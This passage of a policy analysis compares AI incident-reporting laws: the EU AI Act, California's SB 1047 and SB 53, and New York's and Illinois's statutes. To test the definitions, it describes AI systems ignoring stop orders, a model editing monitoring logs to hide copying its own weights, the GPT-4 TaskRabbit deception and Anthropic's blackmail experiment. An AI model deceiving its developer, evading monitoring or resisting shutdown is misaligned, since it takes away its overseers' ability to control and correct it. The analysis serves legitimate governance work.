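The Omnibus of July 2026 left Article 55, Article 101 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged. It mainly affected high-risk systems. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and the requirements for such systems, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and emergency calls. For AI in products covered by older safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

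The Omnibus does not list Article 73 among the rules it postpones, which are in a different chapter, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little practical effect while the rules that define such systems do not apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore tells financial firms that the reporting obligation starts on the two later dates. Older systems may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, or if public authorities are meant to use it, in which case the provider has until August 2030 to comply. If the Belgian firm had launched its assistant in October 2027, sold it only to private ambulance companies and left the design unchanged, it would have had no duty to report the death, though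 the Canadian developer would still have had one.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The AI Office receives the incident reports for these systems, then passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its representative is based. The same applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The first rule has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. If the Canadian developer had built the emergency-call assistant itself, both reports on the death would have gone to the AI Office. This is an improvement, since the same officials would see what went wrong in the model and in the product built on it.

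The Omnibus also gives the AI Office more work. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had already called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the staff but thought there were too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow the frontier of AI development. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but gives no number and leaves the funding to be decided in the EU's budget procedure.

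The European Commission's guidance on reporting is late. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not issue a draft until that September and took comments until 7 November. The draft was meant to clarify definitions, give practical examples and explain how the duty relates to other laws. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

Even a final version may not help the developers of general-purpose models much. The draft from the European Commission (2025) expressly leaves out their duty under Article 55, so for guidance on that duty they have the template and the Code. They share the definition in Article 3(49) with high-risk providers, so they could borrow the draft's explanation of, for example, when harm to health is serious. But the draft doesn't explain how a model can be involved in a system's incident, or whether a stolen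 model counts as an incident before anyone has misused it.

As of October 2026, neither the AI Office nor any developer appears to have published a serious-incident report under Article 55. Companies may still have filed some, since the reports are confidential and a company that has told the AI Office about a death has little reason to tell everyone else. But without even a published annual count of reports, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are complying.

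## How California defined a critical safety incident

California wrote its definition specifically for AI, whereas the EU adapted its definition of a serious incident from product law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required reports of events that made a catastrophe more likely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Wiener's SB 53 became law in 2025. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them count only after harm has occurred.

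### SB 1047 and its 72-hour deadline

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. In June 2024 no known model was that large. A developer would have had 72 hours after learning of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to tell a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The definition is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as the committee planned to amend it. An incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

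- the model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident
- technical or administrative controls on the model fail critically
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model autonomously doing something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too.

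An incident would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. Suppose an engineer left a model's weights on an unprotected server for a weekend and a stranger downloaded them. The developer would have had to report this within 72 hours of finding out, provided the download demonstrably made a mass-casualty attack more likely. That condition could have caused disputes. A copy in the hands of a terrorist group clearly raises the risk, but the developer might not know who the stranger was.

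The Division would also have published anonymised safety reports and issued guidance on the kinds of event likely to amount to a state of emergency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly quotes at length, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. None of the quoted objections concerned incident reporting, which is one way to gather such evidence.

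### The California Report's case for reporting

Newsom then sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It takes no position on any bill, but it has a chapter on "adverse event reporting", the medical term for incident reporting.

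The working group started from the premise that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Regulators cannot list every possible harm in advance, but they can learn about dangers nobody had thought of if they define incidents by outcomes, such as material harm to life, property or finances. Reports from several companies might reveal a weakness their systems share, and companies might fix problems earlier to avoid larger failures and lawsuits. Existing regulators could act on some reports without new powers over AI, and the rest would show gaps in the law.

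The working group drew on precedents from several fields. In the United States, aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, vehicle defects to the road safety regulator, and cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Health problems after vaccination go to a system that two federal health agencies run together. The group used NASA's aviation scheme as an example of confidential reporting. Its only precedent from AI was the OECD's monitor, which it praised for a design that could reach a broad audience.

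The vaccine system accepts reports of potential side effects without proof that the vaccine caused them. SB 53 is stricter because two of its categories require that an event "results in" or is "causing" death or bodily injury. Causation may be hard to establish when a model was only one of several things that went wrong.

The chapter's list of benefits builds on a recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of experts that advised the US president. The working group also recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, much as CSET had proposed in 2024. Helen Toner of CSET and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another think tank, reviewed a draft of the report, but this does not show that the idea came from either of them.

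The working group left lawmakers to decide which events to report, what information to include, who should report and who should receive the reports. Wiener gave SB 53 a closed list of four kinds of incident instead of following the suggestion to define incidents broadly by outcome. A new kind of harm that fits none of the four need not be reported, however serious it is.

### Two versions of SB 53

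The four kinds of incident stayed the same during the summer of 2025, but their conditions changed. The table compares the 8 July version of the bill with the September text that became law.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights | The same, if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | The same words, with a different definition of catastrophic risk |
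| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July text would have required a developer to report that a stranger had downloaded its model weights, even if it could not show that the download had made anything more dangerous. In that respect the draft was stricter than SB 1047. The September text requires a report only once someone is hurt.

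The July version also covered all of a large developer's foundation models (broadly trained models that can do many tasks), including small ones. The September version covers only those above the compute threshold.

For part of the summer, the bill included a fifth kind of incident. The Assembly's privacy committee added it in July to cover the first time a model reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk, as defined in the developer's own published safety protocol. The California Assembly's analysis quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Under the amendment, OpenAI would have had to tell the state when a model crossed a threshold like that. CSET would have left this kind of discovery to voluntary reporting. Developers wrote the thresholds themselves and could have set them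 high, but the amendment would have given the state a warning before anyone was harmed.

The September text dropped the fifth category, but the committee's explanation of the bill that month still gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident to report to law enforcement immediately. If the police seize the weapon before anyone uses it, there is no harm, and the discovery does not seem to fit any of the four remaining categories.

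The definition of catastrophic risk changed too. The committee broadened it by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. Other changes narrowed it. In July the harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but by September it had to come from a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model now had to carry it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, whereas the July version only required the model to assist.

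Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware, chooses the targets itself and shuts down 20 hospitals at once, and 60 patients die. Under the July version of the bill, the developer would have had to report this because its model had assisted the attack. Under the law as enacted, the developer probably does not have to report it, because people directed the attack throughout. If the gang had stolen the model's weights, the developer would have to report the incident under the first category.

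The California Assembly's September analysis lists ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". It does not specify which opponent asked for which change, but the opponents' July letters give some clues.

### Supporters and opponents of SB 53

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. In July the Secure AI Project and its allies pointed out that AI companies themselves warned of serious risks, yet no law required them to tell the public how they managed those risks or to report serious incidents. They called the list of incidents "tightly defined", and the September changes narrowed it further.

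Among the companies building the most advanced models, only Anthropic registered support for SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would write into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Without such a law, it argued, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not think the development of powerful AI would pause until one passed. More than 50 organisations had registered support by September, including the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents.

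The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill. It said in July that "catastrophic risk" was vague, that evading human control was a highly abstract danger, and that companies might face investigation over what a model could do rather than what it "has demonstrably done". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it changed. Their July letter made several complaints about the definitions:

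- "Catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped confusingly.
- Ordinary software can already assist in a cyberattack, so the bill covered risks that had nothing to do with advanced AI.
- Developers could not feasibly report incidents in products that other companies had built on their models.

The letter also suggested exclusions from the definition, including publicly available data, federal operations and cases in which a model's contribution was not material. The enacted law excludes all three. The September text merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" and no longer counted mere assistance with a cyberattack. The trade groups got much of what they had asked for, though this does not prove that their letter caused the changes.

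Their letter before the September hearing still asked the legislature to relieve developers of responsibility for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, but the definition of a critical safety incident contains no explicit exemption for this. If another company retrains a frontier model and the new version injures someone, the original developer could still argue that the incident no longer pertains to its own model.

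Some opponents also wanted the bill to cover risky models from companies of any size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that a small company could build an influential model.

### Stolen weights and loss of control

Two categories in the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, depend only on death or bodily injury, regardless of the number of victims or the severity of the injury.

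One type of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report a theft of weights if, for example, the thieves remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack a hospital, and a patient is injured when an infusion pump stops. If the thieves instead sell the weights to a rival company that uses them to improve its chatbot, and nobody is injured, the developer has no duty to report. The EU's Code of Practice arguably requires a report of the theft itself.

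This condition matters most because it delays reporting. If thieves take the weights in March and a patient is injured in October, the theft does not become a reportable critical safety incident until October. The state loses seven months in which it could have warned hospitals. Even in October, the developer might not know its model was involved, because the thieves are unlikely to reveal which model they used.

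A company that releases its model weights publicly has little to report under the category for unauthorised access, because anyone is allowed to download them. Harm from such a model would have to fit one of the other three categories to be reportable.

The other category is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". If an AI agent operating a robot arm in a laboratory ignores an order to stop and breaks a technician's wrist, the developer must report it. If the agent ignores the same order while working on a bank's computers and destroys records, costing customers $200 million, the developer doesn't have to report it, because nobody is physically hurt. Both events were reportable under the July version of the bill. Under the enacted text, property damage matters only through the definition of catastrophic risk, which counts it only above $1 billion.

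SB 53 does not define loss of control. The term clearly seems to include a model that resists being stopped, and it probably excludes a model that makes a mistake. The pharmacy chatbot and the Belgian emergency-call assistant were doing their intended jobs and got the answers wrong, so nobody lost control of them in any ordinary sense. Both could be serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, but neither fits California's list. Ordinary errors may well injure far more people than runaway models do, so this gap is large if the law is meant to help people learn from harm, and smaller if it is meant only to catch catastrophes.

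### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The remaining two categories depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It has three main elements. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work with the model, including storing or using it, must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. And the harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

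- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

For each limit in the definition, including the exclusions, the table gives one invented event that qualifies and one that doesn't. Each event is assumed to meet the rest of the definition.

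| Line in the definition | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people | An attack kills 12 people and seriously injures 40 | An attack kills 12 people and seriously injures 38 |
| Single incident | One attack on a hospital network kills 60 patients | Twenty separate attacks kill three patients each |
| Help with a weapon | A model guides an amateur through making a nerve agent | A model writes the amateur's job application to a chemical company |
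| No meaningful human oversight | An agent breaks into a water company and changes the chemical doses, with nobody checking its work | A criminal directs the same attack and approves each step |
| Evading control | A model running a chemical plant ignores its operator's order to stop, and the plant explodes | A model runs the plant exactly as its operator instructed, and the plant explodes |
| Public information | A model supplies a missing step that no public source explains | A model repeats a method from a textbook in a public library |
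| Federal government | A foreign intelligence service sets a model loose in a power grid | A US federal agency does so in a lawful operation |
| Other software | A model finds the security flaw that an attack program exploits | A model corrects the spelling in the program's manual |
| Value of shares | An attack destroys $2 billion of factory equipment | News of an attack takes $2 billion off a company's share price |

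The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's advice on nerve agents by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. If a model gathers facts from 40 obscure papers and turns them into clear instructions, those instructions could fall outside the exclusion even though every fact was public. Lawyers could dispute how much rewriting makes the form different.

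These thresholds determine what counts as the second category of incident, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If a model gives expert help to a group that releases a nerve agent and kills 60 people, the developer must report it. If the same release kills 12 people and injures nobody else, the developer probably does not have to report it. The law defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it is hard to see how that risk has materialised with only 12 casualties. One could still argue that the 12 deaths are harm from a danger that might have killed hundreds.

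The state is unlikely to first learn of an incident in this category from a company's report, because an attack that kills more than 50 people will be in the news long before any company files one. The report could still be useful, because investigators may not know that an AI model was involved or which one it was.

### Deception outside a test

The fourth category is the only one that does not require harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

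This category covers only deception of the developer. During testing, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The California Assembly's analyses cite this as an example of worrying behaviour, but it would not fit the category even outside a test, because the model deceived the worker and not OpenAI.

The deception must also subvert controls or monitoring, as when a model alters the logs that its developer uses to supervise it. A model that claims to have checked 500 files when it checked only 50 has deceived its developer, but it may have been skipping work rather than escaping supervision.

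The last condition, which the legislature added in September, is the hardest to apply. Suppose a model working on its developer's computers edits the monitoring logs to hide that it has copied its own weights to an outside server. That shows a greater risk that the model could evade control and do enormous damage, so the developer should report it. Suppose instead that the model edits the logs only to hide that it used a forbidden shortcut to finish a spreadsheet. The July version of the bill would have required the developer to report this too. Under the enacted text, the developer can argue that it doesn't have to, because the incident shows no added catastrophic risk.

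The reply is not entirely convincing, because a model that hides a trivial shortcut has shown that it can defeat the monitoring and could use the same trick to hide something dangerous. SB 53 also does not say how much the risk must increase or what to compare it with. The developer makes the first judgement, and outsiders will rarely be able to challenge it because the evidence is in the developer's own logs. SB 1047's reports also depended on an increase in risk, which was that bill's main difficulty, but SB 53 applies this condition to only one kind of event.

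The exception for evaluations protects a common kind of safety research. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. If companies had to report every test that drew out such behavior, the state would receive many reports of staged events, and companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

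The exception applies only to tests designed to elicit this behaviour. It would cover a test in which researchers tell a model it will be shut down, give it a way to disable a monitor and watch whether it lies about doing so. But if a model taking a mathematics test disables the company's real monitoring system without any prompting, and hides this in order to copy its weights elsewhere, the exception does not apply, because the test was designed to measure mathematical ability. The exception also does not cover ordinary training or everyday work inside the company.

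The exception applies only to this category. If a model in a deception test got out of control and injured someone, the developer would still have to report the injury.

The exception also leaves out some of the best evidence, because a well-designed test may reveal a dangerous tendency months before it appears in real work. The state might learn of the tendency from a large developer's summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but those need not give details of particular tests.

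The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. If the definition of a critical safety incident proves too broad or too narrow, the Legislature would have to reconsider it without advice from that review.

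## Filing and handling a report in California, New York and Illinois

Once a developer decides that an event fits one of California's four categories, section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code governs how the developer reports it and how the state handles the report. The section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers the state's handling in more detail than the report's contents.

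In a fuller version of the invented robot-arm accident, a San Francisco company makes a frontier model, and a San Diego laboratory uses an agent built on it to run a robot arm overnight. On Thursday 4 March 2027 the agent keeps working after two orders to stop, and the arm breaks a technician's wrist. The laboratory cuts the power, reviews its records and tells the developer on Monday 8 March. The developer accepts that this was a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so it has to report the accident.

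### When the 15 days begin

A frontier developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The developer in this case learned of the injury on 8 March, so it must report by 23 March. The four days the laboratory spent on its records do not count toward the 15 days.

It is less clear how much a developer has to know before it has discovered an incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a reasonable likelihood that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. California's text has no such phrase. If the laboratory's records were patchy and the developer spent six weeks working out whether the agent had disobeyed or a motor had jammed, it could argue that it had not discovered an incident until the investigation ended, because before then it knew only of a broken wrist.

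The deception category raises the same problem inside the company. Engineers might discover on 1 June that a model has altered its monitoring logs, and a risk committee might decide on 20 June that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the 15 days run from the engineers' discovery, the report is due on 16 June, before the committee meets. If they run from the committee's decision, a company can postpone its deadline by delaying the meeting. The first reading better fits the purpose of prompt reporting, but the statute does not specify which applies.

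### Emergencies

A developer has only 24 hours to report an incident of this kind if it learns that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer realised on 9 March that 11 other laboratories were running robot arms on the same version of the agent, and that any of those arms could fail to stop, it would be hard to argue that nobody was in imminent danger.

The developer must then tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That might be the workplace safety regulator for a dangerous robot arm, or the FBI for an attack on a water company. This lets the warning go straight to people who can act on it. But the developer has to choose the agency quickly, and the one it picks may know nothing about AI. The section does not require that agency to tell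 Cal OES.

The safer reading of the statute is that a company must submit both the emergency notice and the ordinary 15-day report. Because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the emergency rule, a company might conclude that the notice replaces the report, but then the most dangerous incidents could be missing from the state's own records.

The 24-hour limit applies only when an incident still poses a danger. If the San Diego arm were the only one of its kind and somebody had unplugged it, the developer would have the full 15 days, however bad the injury. Summaries of the law often get this rule slightly wrong. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for instance, at one point applies the 24-hour limit to any incident that "involves death or serious bodily injury".

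The rule also covers only critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights counts as one only after it has caused an injury. A developer that learns thieves are about to use its stolen weights against a hospital therefore has no duty under this section to report the threat within 24 hours.

### The four fields

The statute requires the reporting form to include four things.

| Field | What the developer might write |
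|---|---|
| Date of the incident | 4 March 2027 |
| Why it qualifies as a critical safety incident | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury |
| A short and plain statement of what happened | An agent running on our model continued to move a robot arm after two orders to stop. The arm broke a technician's wrist, and the laboratory cut the power |
| Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model | No. The laboratory is a customer |

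A developer could complete this form in ten minutes, which suits a first report. The second field is the most useful because it makes the company apply the legal definition in writing. After a few dozen reports, Cal OES would know how the industry interprets "loss of control".

The four fields leave out which version of the model was involved, who else uses it, what caused the failure and what the company has done about it. Signatories of the EU's Code must supply all of these except the full customer list. The four fields are a minimum, so Cal OES could ask for more, but a developer could reply that the law does not require it to answer.

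A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. Suppose that in April the San Diego developer finds that when its agent's memory fills up, the agent discards older instructions, including orders to stop. Other companies' agents may well do the same, so this is the most valuable fact in the case. The developer can keep it to itself, whereas the EU's Code would require it in the final report.

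### Reports from the public

Members of the public and developers report through the same portal. Its page is under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of Cal OES that deals with cyber threats. Cal OES describes submissions there as confidential.

The injured technician could file a report herself. She knows the date and what happened, but she may not know which company's model ran the arm, let alone whether it took more than 10^26 operations to train. Explaining why the event "qualifies" is close to giving a legal opinion. Even if she gets these points wrong, her report could alert the state to an incident that the developer had kept quiet about, as long as somebody reads it. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

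### What the state does with a report

The section does not define a review or set a deadline for one. It gives Cal OES no power to demand the agent's logs or question the engineers. In the San Diego case, an official could read the four fields and telephone the developer, but would depend on the developer's cooperation to learn more.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may then pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Other developers are not listed as recipients. Cal OES might informally warn them about agents that fail to retain orders to stop, but it does not have to. TWA had received no such warning before its crash near Dulles.

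In California, one office receives reports and a separate official, the Attorney General, can sue. This only superficially resembles aviation's separation of NASA from the FAA, because nothing in the section stops the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it.

Reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which journalists and others can request state documents. If a newspaper heard about the broken wrist and asked Cal OES for the report, the agency could refuse. The exemption also covers employees' reports about their own companies. It protects commercial secrets and details that could help an attacker, but it applies equally to information that would only embarrass a company.

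The public will instead get an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the office must send this report to the Legislature and the Governor. Outsiders should be able to read each report, because the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, has a column for a link to it.

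Aggregation works well for hundreds of similar events but poorly for a few. If Cal OES reviewed only one loss-of-control incident in a year, it could hardly describe the incident without identifying the company, so it might publish little more than the count. Even a count of one or zero would be useful. The figures will not include reports from the public that Cal OES chooses not to review.

### Confidential summaries of internal risk

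Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. For example, a developer that used a model to write most of its code might summarise tests of whether the model could disable the company's monitoring.

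The summaries of developers' internal risk assessments may give the state its earliest warning, and they are also the most closely guarded documents it receives under SB 53. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets officials share incident reports does not mention the summaries, nor does the clause on the annual report. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal risk assessments publicly. A California Legislature analysis lists the switch to confidential summaries among the late amendments.

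The summaries' usefulness depends on how candid they are. A company could send two reassuring paragraphs each quarter, and an official who had not seen the underlying tests would struggle to tell whether the reassurance was justified.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document (which would include the quarterly summaries), or makes materially false statements about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The technician could not use SB 53 to sue the developer for failing to report, but she could still bring an ordinary injury claim.

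An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. The final maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that can face it. A developer that cared only about money could find it cheaper to stay silent than to risk lawsuits or a delayed product launch. The damage to its reputation if the concealment came out would probably matter more than the penalty.

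A concealed incident is most likely to come out through an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets them sue if it happens. CalMatters describes the protection as covering people whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, so an outside tester who noticed an unreported incident would have less protection than a covered employee.

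### Cal OES's first year

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, how many people handle them, or any regulations or guidance on what to report. The nearest thing to guidance came after the Hugging Face breach. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's Homeland Security Division, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A spokesperson later told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published the article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

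Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. A lack of reports to Cal OES could therefore mean that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are not reporting, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of *The California Report*, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 AI companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. He expected the law's effect to depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

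Cal OES has some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, now works there. The report lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. One specialist may be enough while reports are rare, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

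### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state then rewrote much of it to match California's wording. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, followed in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical, but the deadlines are very different.

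| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers of any revenue | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
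| Definition | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly identical to California's | Nearly identical to California's |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, describes it in much the same terms as California's rule.

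The laws apply to developers based in other states. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. If the San Francisco developer is large and sells its model nationwide, it could have to report the San Diego accident in all three states. The reports to New York and Illinois would be due on 11 March and California's on 23 March. The company would probably send all three states the same report on 11 March, so California's 15-day deadline may soon matter little to large developers.

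Three days is short, but the four-field report does not require a company to identify the root cause. The stronger objection to the deadline is that a company may need longer to decide whether an event qualifies, particularly in the deception category. A company in doubt could file anyway, which would give officials some false alarms, or delay concluding that it had an incident.

Illinois also has the strongest checks on companies that fail to report incidents. Its Attorney General receives the reports directly, and from 2028 large developers must pay for an annual independent audit, which might uncover unreported incidents in a company's records. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers there must also run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised one.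 New York has no whistleblower provisions, so its new office will depend more on what companies choose to tell it.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the disclosure approach the three states share. He argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so compulsory transparency is the right place to start. This is a good argument for making companies publish their safety plans, but a weaker one for California's incident reports, which only officials can see.

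### Replacing the state report with a federal one

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if Cal OES has designated that rule by regulation. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The rule does not have to require reports to California.

A developer that wants to follow the designated federal standard instead of the state's declares this to Cal OES. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's, and breaking the federal standard violates SB 53. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must cancel the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

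The option would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES might stop hearing about incidents. If every large developer switched, the agency's annual report could be almost empty even in a year with many incidents, unless federal officials shared what they knew.

A designated federal document can be either a law or guidance, even if the guidance is voluntary at the federal level. A developer that opted into the guidance would then be legally bound by it in California. A future administration that disliked regulation could therefore publish a reporting standard with no penalties of its own, and California's Attorney General could enforce it.

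For now there seems to be nothing to designate. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted in November 2026 that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require incident reporting but that none had become law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier-model provisions of one draft, the Great American AI Act, closely track the state laws. A federal law could also override the state laws altogether, leaving no state duty for the equivalence clause to replace. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as unclear whether offering companies a federal alternative makes the state laws any safer from a preemption challenge.

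## What the laws took from the proposals and what they left out

CSET wanted a law requiring companies to report AI incidents, and by 2026 the EU and California both had one. CSET and CLTR also asked for other measures to accompany such a law. The table compares their requests with the rules that developers of the most advanced models now face. CLTR's entries are sparse because its 2024 paper, as Shaffer Shane summarised it, made only three requests, all to one government department.

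| Feature | CSET | CLTR | EU, for systemic-risk models | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Yes | Not in 2024, but yes in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary and public channels | Both | Not among its 2024 requests | In part: Code signatories must tell users where they can report | Both, through the Cal OES portal |
| Standard, detailed form | Nine parts | A reporting framework for public bodies | Nine items, under the Code | Four fields |
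| Near misses | Compulsory | Not among its 2024 requests | Only as background to a serious incident | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk |
| Independent investigation | A new agency | Investigators inside the department | No: the company finds the cause, and the AI Office can demand information | No: Cal OES reviews reports |
| Shared public database | Common data for researchers, with public access undecided | A trial government database | No: reports are confidential | No: an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
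| Protection for reporters | Anonymity as an option | Not among its 2024 requests | EU whistleblower law covers staff who report breaches of the Act | A ban on retaliation against some staff |

### Compulsory reports

Both laws made reporting mandatory, the feature for which CSET had the best figures. Dixon and Frase cite an analysis of medical errors in New York, where hospitals reported 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003 under the state's mandatory scheme. Over roughly the same years, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and runs a voluntary scheme, received 176 reports from the state. The Joint Commission asks only about deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all of a ratio of more than 60 to 1.

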